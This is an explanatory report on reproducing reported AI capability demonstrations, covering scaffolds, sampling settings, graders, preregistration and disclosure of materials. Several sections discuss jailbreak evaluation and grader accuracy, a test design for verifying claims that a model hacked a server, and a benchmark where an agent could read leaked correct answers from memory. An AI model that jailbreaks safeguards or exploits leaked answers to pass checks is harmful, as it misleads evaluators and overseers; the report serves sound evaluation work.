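# How to reproduce a reported AI capability from prompts, scaffolds and transcripts

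## What a capability demonstration is made of

A capability demonstration is one or more runs of an AI model that someone offers as evidence of what the model can do, such as repair a large program or find a security flaw in one. The reporter is whoever makes the claim, and the verifier is whoever tries to reproduce the result. The result depends on the reporter's instructions, software, machines and judging rule as well as the model, so a verifier who changes any part of that setup may get a different result from the same model.

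### From tokens to agents

A large language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words or single characters. A token for Anthropic's Claude models is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this for every token in the reply.

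Temperature controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens it to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. In an example in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only A and B to sample from. Anthropic warns that identical requests can return different outputs even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Each token affects all the later ones, so one different token near the start can change the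 rest of a long run.

Several of the newest models no longer offer these controls. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests to GPT-6 Astra must leave out temperature and cannot ask for log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens). These models still have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The default differs between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists it as "high" for those two models and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5, so a request that omits the setting runs one level higher on Fable and Mythos than on Opus.

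On its own, a model only produces text. A scaffold, often called a harness, is the code that turns the model into an agent, a system that acts over many steps. The scaffold sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions), a task prompt and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The scaffold also handles errors, shortens the conversation when it grows too long, and ends the run when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. The environment consists of the machines, files, software versions and network access that the tools work with.

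The transcript records the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, determines whether the run succeeded.

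### The parts that produce the result

Ten things jointly produce the result of a demonstration, and a difference in any of them can change it.

| Part | How a difference can change the outcome |
|---|---|
| Model version | Another version may lack the ability, or may refuse the task. |
| Sampling settings | Lower effort leaves less reasoning before each action; higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common. |
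| System prompt and task prompt | A hint about where to look can turn a long search into a quick check. |
| Scaffold | Code that trims old messages may delete a clue the model needs later. |
| Tools | Without a debugger or web access, the model must guess at what it could have looked up. |
| Environment | Too little memory kills a program that would have finished; a leftover file can give away the answer. |
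| Budget of time and tokens | A one-hour limit rules out success on a task that takes the model two hours. |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds once in 50 tries will probably fail all of a verifier's five. |
| Human help | A person who answers a question or rules out a false lead does part of the work. |
| Grader | A strict grader rejects right answers, and a lax one accepts wrong ones. |

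Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common grader. Many of the tasks involve software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Vats and Golev (2026) reported a smaller effect in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. Pass rates for the same models differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. However, the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. For a verifier on a fixed budget, this difference can also affect the pass rate, because a scaffold that needs many times the tokens can hit the limit before the model finishes.

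Benchmark averages can also hide whether an agent can do a particular task, which is usually what a verifier has to check. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks an agent solves while leaving its overall score about the same. It also measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research results.

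The environment can change results even when everything else stays fixed. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes experiments in which Anthropic ran one Claude model with one scaffold on one set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than under the strictest limits. Increasing memory and processing power up to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes, and success rates stayed within the noise. Above that level, the agent could also use approaches that needed more resources, such as installing large software libraries. On a different benchmark with lighter tasks, five times the memory added only about 1.5 points. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its service slows under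 heavy traffic. A developer can avoid this by reserving hardware, which an outside verifier usually cannot do.

Small mismatches can also cause failures. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node than the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node, and the grader then crashed.

Faults in tasks and graders can outweigh all of this. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, but the figures do not show how much each change contributed. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark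 of command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Such faults can therefore undermine a claim about what a model can or cannot do even when they have little effect on rankings.

A flawed grader at least takes little work to correct. The current maintainers of Terminal-Bench rerun the agents after a change to the prompts, tools, data or computing resources, but only rescore the existing runs after a change to the grader alone. A verifier with full records of the original runs can likewise check a suspected flaw in the grader without calling the model.

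Human help is harder for outsiders to detect, and recent models create more occasions for it. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to pause for clarification when the answer could change the result, and users can send it corrections while it works. A reporter who clarified the task twice ran a different demonstration from a verifier who didn't intervene. OpenAI also warns that Astra is sensitive to instructions in files it can read, so a forgotten notes file in the reporter's folder can act as a second prompt.

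Results can vary by chance even between runs with matching setups. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish this variation from failures that occur when the prompt is reworded, a tool returns an error, or data fields arrive in a different order. Across 15 models, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

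### Who repeats outside claims, and what depends on it

Developers are often the first to investigate a claim about their own model. They can run the exact version on their own hardware, and they have the most to lose if the claim is true. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities and sometimes get access before release. Academics mostly work through endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models to paying users. Security firms test claims about hacking because their clients need to know whether a reported attack works.

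The stakes are highest when a claim contradicts a developer's statement that its model lacks some dangerous ability. Developers use such statements to justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards. If an outside demonstration holds up, the developer loses that justification, and the model may already be in wide use. If the demonstration depended on a lax grader or undisclosed human help, new restrictions would burden legitimate users without improving safety.

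A statement of inability is also easier to get wrong than a statement of ability. One sound success shows that a model can do a task under some set-up, whereas a failure shows only that it did not do the task under the set-up tried. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites forecasting work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a programming benchmark when the testers made little effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% when they made more. A developer that had tested only with little effort would have badly understated what its model could do. Verifiers can make the same mistake. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

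Unequal access can also cause false failures. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same capabilities, but only organizations verified by Anthropic can use Mythos, and Fable has safety classifiers that decline some requests. A university group using Fable could therefore get refusals on a task where a security firm using Mythos had succeeded, and it would be wrong to count those refusals as inability.

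### Reproducing, replicating, re-running and rebuilding

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has standard terms for repeating someone else's work. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced when a different team obtains the measurement, to a stated precision and over multiple trials, with the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. For a computational experiment, this means an independent group gets the same result using the author's own artifacts, such as code and data. A result is replicated when a different team obtains it with a different measuring system, using artifacts that the team developed completely independently. The ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so its earlier badges use them the other way round.

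Neither definition suits a commercial model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, give two reasons: the model may have changed since the original work, and the published materials are often incomplete. A verifier who sends the reporter's prompts to the reporter's endpoint has the reporter's artifacts, but cannot be sure of having the same measuring system. The work is not a replication, because the verifier did not develop the artifacts independently.

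The service around a model can change even when the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) include several examples from autumn 2026. On October 7 the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's hosted agent service stopped opening web addresses that had not already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. On November 3 the notes listed a watermark on text from three models already on sale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due for retirement on November 30, after which nobody could repeat a demonstration with it through Anthropic's own endpoint. Saved records do not fully solve the problem. According to Anthropic, if a verifier replays a reporter's conversation with Claude Fable 5.2 from an unlinked account, the service drops the model's stored reasoning, but the request still succeeds.

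This report therefore uses "re-run" for repeating a demonstration with the reporter's own materials, and "rebuild" for repeating it with materials the verifier had to reconstruct. In both, "fidelity" means how closely the verifier's set-up matches the original in ways that affect the result.

Re-runs often fail before the model is run. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 software engineering papers from 2024 that used language models. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied materials that looked usable, but only five of those sets were complete enough to run. The team fully reproduced none of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

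Rebuilding introduces its own kind of error, which Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) isolated in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, withheld the original code and results, and had them write the analysis again. Human checkers had already confirmed that every paper's own code produced its published results, so a mismatch was evidence of a problem with the rebuild, not with the finding. The three best agents got the sign of the estimated effects right more than 85% of the time and landed within the original margin of error more than 70% of the time. Most of the misses occurred because the papers had not described their methods fully enough.

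## Stating the claim and fixing the test of success in advance

A report that an AI "built a C compiler" (a program that turns C code into software a computer can run) can be true but too vague to test. Anthropic ran that experiment with Claude agents at a cost of about $20,000, and the compiler could handle the Linux kernel. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics saw a program well short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both groups were judging the same program against different claims. The paper recommends stating which capability a test measures and what would follow from a success. A verifier can apply this by rewriting the report as specific claims that a run could support or count against.

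### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a news story says that a new model fixes software bugs that defeat human engineers. It may contain up to four claims:

- Existence: the model fixed a particular bug at least once.
- Frequency: the model fixes that bug in a given share of runs.
- Comparison: the model does so more often than an older model, or than engineers working without it.
- Attribution: the fix came from the model, not from the scaffold, a human hint or a leaked answer.

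One success settles an existence claim if the result is real, the grader was right to accept it, and the run stayed within the stated rules. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. After two rehearsals, they ran the full task once, and Apple published the app. This showed that an agent could do the task with the help the team recorded, but it is little evidence of how often further attempts would succeed.

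Failed runs cannot refute an existence claim such as "the model can fix this bug", because an untried run or set-up might succeed. Adding limits solves this. If the claim is "the model fixes this bug in at least one run in ten, with this scaffold and $50 per run", a long series of failures under those conditions counts heavily against it. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that many reports of reasoning by language models are not scientific claims, because outsiders lack the information needed to disprove them. He wants developers to publish the training data and the training algorithm. Commercial developers rarely do, so a verifier usually has to test a narrower claim.

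A frequency claim needs the result of every run, including the failures, and a definition of what counts as one attempt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied methods of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They point out that a method with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. If a reporter counts tasks solved within 90 tries and a verifier counts single tries, they could therefore publish 60% and 1% for the same model and both be correct.

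A comparison needs the same tools, budget and grader on both sides. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on one model. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the second only one, but it trailed by 50 points when each could use at most five. The team also changed how the first method searched, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

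The usual control for a comparison is an older model in the same scaffold. If the reporter tuned that scaffold to the newer model, the verifier should also run the older one in a scaffold that suits it. For a claim about how a model affects people's performance, the control is a group with the same task and time but no access to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks reporters to describe how they recruited the human group and how its test differed from the model's. If they had no human group, it asks them to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

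Attributing a success to a particular cause requires the most controls, because a successful run does not show what caused it. Each control changes one possible cause and keeps the others fixed.

| Control | Rival explanation | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | The grader accepts almost anything | If it passes, a pass by the real model means little. |
| A much weaker model in the same scaffold | The scaffold does the work | A similar success rate points to the scaffold, or to an easy task. |
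| The same model without the hint | A person supplied the key step | If successes stop, the claim holds only with the hint. |
| The same model without web access | The model looked up a published solution | If successes continue, lookup does not explain them. |
| An altered task with a different answer | The model memorized the answer in training | If the model gives the old answer, it was probably recalling it. |

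Answers have leaked in practice. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark for GPU code that left the correct results in memory, where an agent's program could read them. Human help is easier to trace if the reporter releases complete transcripts. Mossel notes that the transcript of one conversation may not be enough, because many chat services carry over summaries of earlier conversations.

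Some human help has nothing to do with the capability being tested. In the App Store test, people stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details the team had given it earlier. The team had told the agent beforehand that only avoidable help would count against it, and they reported avoidable and unavoidable help separately. They acknowledged that classing the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call.

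### What to write down before the first run

A verifier who chooses the success rule after seeing the outputs may unintentionally choose the one that gives the expected answer. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a model re-analyze the data behind 169 published studies. It matched the original effect size within a narrow margin in 24% of the studies and within a wider margin in 50%, and it reached the same overall conclusion in 80%. A verifier who had not fixed the rule in advance could report any of these figures as the reproduction rate.

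The written plan should cover at least these points:

- The success condition, as something observable. "All 40 hidden tests pass on a clean copy of the program" is better than "the model fixes the bug".
- The grader, including its exact code or instructions, and who decides disputed cases.
- The budget of time, tokens and money for each run, and the number of tries allowed.
- The stopping rule, meaning how many runs there will be and which faults, such as an outage, make a run void.
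- Partial success, meaning which intermediate results count and how the verifier will report them.

The stopping rule matters because stopping at the first success, though tempting, inflates the estimated success rate. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, a verifier who stops at the first success, on run n, and reports a success rate of 1/n will report about 26% on average.

Small omissions from the plan can also change a result. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own study of whether models give the same output when asked the same thing repeatedly. Only one of seven claims and assumptions held up. He had not recorded his rule for merging repeated measurements, and an equally reasonable rule moved the main figure by 7.1 percentage points. The documentation also described a tolerance as relative, while the code treated it as absolute. Of 98 cases, 50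 met the criterion under one reading and 80 under the other.

Sarkar had also reported that models from two developers were inaccessible. The cause was probably his own software, which gave up after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure, and he withdrew the claim. In a later check of 11 models, eight failed under a tight limit on output length but returned valid answers when he raised it. A verifier who did not set the limits in advance and record them could easily report such failures as a lack of ability.

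Rehearsals catch some of these faults, so the best time to finalize the plan is after a dry run and before the first run that counts. Preregistration means depositing the plan with a timestamp at that point. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) provides a compact model for agent runs. The researchers registered the models, settings, time limits and a cryptographic hash of every file (a short code that changes if the file does). They promised to report every run they started, and not to exclude or repeat any run after seeing its result. After three of the five planned runs, they changed the plan to count an earlier pilot as well. They disclosed the change and when they made it, so readers can decide how much weight to give it.

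Preregistration can be stricter when the claim is about models in general. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol that was registered on March 25, 2026, and then tested on models that did not exist on that date. The first eligible release served as the confirmatory test, and five later ones were labeled exploratory. This prevents researchers from adjusting the method until it gives the desired answer on a known model. Most verifiers are checking a claim about a model already on sale, but they can reuse a registered protocol on its successor.

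Reporters can make the verifier's job easier by registering their plans too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reports on AI tests, covers whether a public, timestamped plan stated the intended claims and the rules for excluding tasks. In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. If publishing details could help an attacker, they recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute.

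### Splitting up "the model hacked the server"

A claim that a model hacked a server covers at least three achievements, and a model may manage one without the others. To test them, a verifier can set up an isolated copy of the server and a second copy without the security flaw. Each run gets a new random secret, which the model cannot have memorized, stored where only a successful intruder could read it.

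| Claim | Success condition | Partial success | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model found the flaw | Its report matches a description of the fault that the verifier wrote beforehand | It names the right component but the wrong fault | The repaired copy, where reporting the same flaw is a false alarm |
| The model built a working attack | Given a description of the flaw, it produces an attack that retrieves the secret from a fresh copy | The attack disrupts the server but does not retrieve the secret | The same attack on the repaired copy, where it should fail |
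| The model completed the attack unaided | From the task prompt alone, it retrieves the secret within the budget | It succeeds after help, and the verifier logs each intervention | The same task with the reporter's hints, to measure their effect |

A single verdict of "reproduced" or "not reproduced" would hide which claims held and whether success depended on hints. Suppose the verifier does ten runs of each test. The model finds the flaw in six, builds a working attack in three, and never completes the attack unaided. Two of the existence claims hold. These runs don't support the headline if readers take it to mean unaided hacking, although ten failures don't refute it. If the model succeeds in four of ten runs with the reporter's hints, the reporter's success most likely depended on them.

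The grader can also check the secret, which is firmer evidence than the model's own claim that it got in. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist of good practice to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of cyberattack tasks, and the resulting corrections cut its overestimate of agents' abilities by 33 percentage points.

### How a loose grader creates a capability

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work. Some of those tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket the airline doesn't let customers change, and the grader counted doing nothing as correct. The empty agent scored higher than one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs. A verifier can catch faults like the one in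 τ-bench with almost no effort by running an empty agent first.

In the best-known example from safety research, Souly, Lu and colleagues (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak result from a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4. The earlier paper had printed the opening of what looked like dangerous instructions. Souly and colleagues generated the response again and published three full versions. All three began much like the printed example, but none contained useful information. The team checked only this showcased response, not every case behind the 43%, although they describe similar results for several other jailbreaks.

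Souly and colleagues blamed graders that count any response without an explicit refusal as a success, and they listed *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) among the work that used this standard. The written rule in that paper was stricter. Yong, Menghini and Bach required a response to encourage the harmful aim or propose at least one applicable action, and they labelled nonsense and responses with no actionable content "unclear". One applicable action is still a weak requirement, which a list of vague steps might meet. The two teams therefore seem to have disagreed partly about how much help a response must give to count as a success.

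StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues built, makes that amount explicit:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1. A vague response rated 0.25 on both qualities scores 0.25, but a grader that looks only for refusals would give it full marks. The team compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On average, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484 on the same scale, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012.

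They also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make models less competent, which helps explain the gap. Scores fell even on harmless exam questions, which models don't normally refuse. Counting non-refusals therefore measures how often a model responds, and can give the highest scores to the jailbreaks that most reduce its competence.

Later studies confirmed that the choice of grader can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three models. One method had a measured success rate of 96.0% when the grader searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when another model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers read the 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request. A grader may also undercount successes. A different method scored zero with a third grader, a trained classifier, but 37.3% under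 the StrongREJECT criteria, and without human labels the team could not tell which was right.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on two sets of responses. The most accurate, JADES, divides each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, though its creators also built the first set, which may have favored it there. StrongREJECT came second on both. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, matched the labels on 85.5% of the second set, but people had rejected about a third of the responses it counted as successes.

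Even the best of these graders is not accurate enough to use alone for a rare capability. On the first set, JADES wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures. If a model succeeds in 5% of runs, a grader with that error rate would accept slightly more failures than successes, so someone has to check each run it accepts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes four conditions for accepting a recorded pass: the agent followed the rules, the benchmark's own grader gives the same verdict again, the agent reported its work honestly, and the result recurs in repeated runs.

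## Obtaining the prompts, code, settings and logs

After writing down the claim and the test of success, the verifier asks the reporter for the prompts, code, settings and logs behind the original result. What the reporter provides largely determines whether the verifier can re-run the original setup or has to rebuild it. Asking early helps, because the reporter may later lose the logs and the provider may withdraw the model.

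### What to request

A full request has ten items. The table puts the most valuable first, so a reporter with little time can start at the top.

| Ask for | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of all runs, including failures, as raw files | The success was a rare one, or a person helped in a way the write-up omits. |
| The exact system prompt, task prompt and any later messages | The wording contained a hint, or the verifier failed because of a paraphrase. |
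| The scaffold code at a named commit (a saved version with its own identifier) | The reporter has changed the code since the original runs. |
| The model identifier that the server returned with each response | The reporter got a different model from the one requested. |
| The date and time of each run | A known update to the service came between the two sets of runs. |
| Sampling and reasoning settings, including any left at their defaults | The reporter's model reasoned for longer, or the verifier's ran out of output. |
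| Versions of all tools and software packages | A newer package behaves differently or no longer works. |
| An image of the environment (a copy of its files and software) | A leftover file gave away the answer, or the verifier lacks a file the task needs. |
| The grader's code or instructions, and its verdict on each run | A lax grader accepted a failure. |
| The number of discarded attempts, with reasons | The reporter chose which runs to count. |

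Transcripts are the first thing to request because they contain much of the other material, often including the dates and the model identifier. The last is the count of discarded attempts, which is only a cross-check if the set of transcripts is complete. If the reporter will release only one successful run, that count becomes the most important number to get.

The returned identifier matters because it can differ from the requested one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had several models judge whether an AI agent's proposed actions were dangerous, and recorded the identifier on every call to three of them. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 by an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different version. In 50 of 112 batches the responses came from Claude Opus 4.8, and in 36 of those the recorded identifier was the only sign of the switch. The study also used an older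 set of verdicts labelled GPT-5.5, with no version, date or temperature, so nobody can check whether a different model produced any of them.

The models in Yang's study could refer an action to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. Five of the study's conclusions also depended on whether the grading counted a referral as catching a dangerous action or missing it.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often 19 models refused biology research questions, is a good example of prompt disclosure. The paper prints the system prompt word for word, names the commit that contains it, and explains how the team passed it to each provider. The team also froze the task prompts before running any model, and reported a temperature of 0.7 and five runs per prompt. They then tried alternative system prompts on five of the models, using a subset of the questions. Refusal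 rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A verifier given only a description such as "a short prompt about biology research" could therefore get a very different result.

### How often published materials are enough

Few published studies supply everything on this list. Angermeir and colleagues tried to re-run software engineering research that used language models. Of the 85 papers they examined, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided materials too incomplete to recover. Fifty papers described their prompts, but only 29 gave the temperature and 14 gave other sampling settings such as top-p. Eight referred to the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

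The team limited its re-runs to the 69 papers that used OpenAI models, five of which had materials complete enough to run.

For each of the five, the team planned 30 runs or as many as $500 would buy. They then used a Bayesian bootstrap to estimate the range that should contain 95% of results. This method gives the observed results random weights, computes the range, repeats both steps (here 10,000 times), and averages the ranges. If the published figure fell inside the resulting range, they considered it likely to be reproducible. They acknowledge that they chose 30 runs for practical reasons rather than by statistical calculation.

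The largest gap was in a study of translating code between programming languages, which had reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded. In 15 runs, at about $30 each, Angermeir and colleagues got a range of 45.6% to 55.3%, and their best run reached only 56%. For translations from Go, the published figure was 85.5% and their range was 50.1% to 54.5%. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The original paper named its model only as GPT-4, so the team had to guess the version, and they also had to build the software for running the translated programs. The gap could come from the model version, from that software, or from an error in the original work. Publishing the returned model identifier and an environment image would have removed the first two explanations.

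The other four results were mixed:

- In a study of summarizing code, none of the published values fell inside the new ranges. The authors' method had beaten a simpler one, but in the re-runs it did worse on two of the three programming languages.
- In a study of writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), 5 of 26 published values were inside. The materials lacked the evaluation code, which the team had to reconstruct.
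- In a study of detecting security flaws, about two-thirds were inside.
- In a study of processing software logs, 25 of 32 were inside, and most of the others were close.

The team counted the last two studies as partly reproducible, but a published figure is easier to match when results vary widely. In the security study, one measure of precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, so almost any published figure in that range would have counted as a match.

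Angermeir and colleagues also recorded what went wrong in the 18 studies that had looked usable. Some had several problems.

| Problem | Studies affected | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files, such as individual scripts | 6 | The complete code, tested on a clean machine |
| Missing or conflicting package versions | 6 | A version list or an environment image |
| Errors in the code, such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer | 5 | A test on a clean machine |
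| Retired models | 5 | Nothing for a re-run, though transcripts would preserve the original evidence |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 | The exact commands for each result |
| Materials that would not run | 2 | An environment image |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 | Code that can resume after a fault |
| A retired outside service | 1 | Saved copies of its responses |

Retired models are the only problem here specific to commercial AI. The rest are ordinary faults in research software, and a colleague would find most of them by running the package on another computer before the reporter sends it.

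A verifier cannot rely on a conference to have checked that a paper's materials are complete and working. The ACM's "reusable" badge, which conferences award after reviewing a paper's materials, requires them to be complete, well documented and working. Angermeir and colleagues examined the materials of 16 papers with this badge about a year after the review. They found that four had incomplete materials, three had materials that did not work and one had inadequate documentation. They could not tell whether the reviewers had missed these faults or the materials had stopped working since. A preliminary check suggested that most authors had not changed their files after the review.

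These papers came from two software engineering conferences in 2024, and the team selected some of them because they had badges, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. A larger check of machine learning research in 2026 also found low rates. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, a group called SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for talks at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These were among the most highly rated of the conference's 23,918 submissions. SAI, whose co-founders include Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims.

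SAI found open code for 104 of the papers but completed 105 reproductions, and Huxiu does not explain the mismatch. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. The causes of failure included missing files, broken dependencies and, for four papers, retired models. One paper reported a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained. Another included a table of scores from a judge model, but its code did not include that model.

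Many of the low scores reflect unfinished tests. The median score was 28% to 30%, but it rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Cost was one obstacle. SAI estimated that a full re-run would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices, more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Angermeir and colleagues, whose main expense was calls to a commercial model, spent $30 to $40 on each of four studies and about $450 on the fifth. Verifying a short demonstration is more likely to cost amounts like theirs, although long agent runs can cost far more.

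A third effort gives a reason not to treat a single failed attempt as final. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced, but independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

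### Why reporters withhold material

Some materials are dangerous to publish. A transcript of a model designing a pathogen or breaking into a server could serve as instructions. Details of a security flaw remain useful to attackers until maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described flaws found by an Anthropic model, more than 99% of which were still unpatched. They withheld the details of those flaws, described their scaffold in outline and paraphrased the main prompt, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

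Those who report a capability also have commercial reasons to withhold these materials. A company may have spent months on a scaffold it sells, or may not want competitors to see how it tests its models. Outsiders find commercial reasons harder to assess than a hazard because they cannot see how much the secret is worth to the company.

A verifier should ask for a separate reason for each item withheld. A hazard may justify keeping a transcript private, but it rarely justifies hiding the number of attempts, the dates, the settings or the model identifier. If a reporter withholds those too, the verifier should say so in the write-up.

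Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a rule for deciding how much a claim can rest on withheld evidence. NeurIPS is a major AI research conference, and the proposal covers papers that say a model is safe enough or below some threshold of danger. Authors would list each such claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

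- Public: anyone can get the prompts, code, grading rules and model version. The claim has full support.
- Controlled: a confidential panel or approved auditors see the materials, and the public gets a summary with reasons for the redactions. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- Restricted: nobody outside sees the materials. The authors may mention the result as context, but cannot use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

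Reviewers could challenge the chosen level, which would make it harder to cite safety just to avoid scrutiny. The same rule works for a claim that a model *has* a dangerous ability. If a reporter shows nobody the evidence, a verifier can record that the reporter made the claim but has no grounds to call it established.

### Substitutes for open materials

**Published hashes.** A reporter can commit to a document without revealing it by publishing its cryptographic hash, h = H(d), where d is the document and H is a public hash function. Once the document is safe to release, the reporter publishes d, and anyone can check that H(d) equals h. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly work out the document from h or produce a second document that matches it. Short, predictable documents are an exception, because an outsider could hash likely guesses until one matched. Adding a long random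 string to the document before hashing prevents this.

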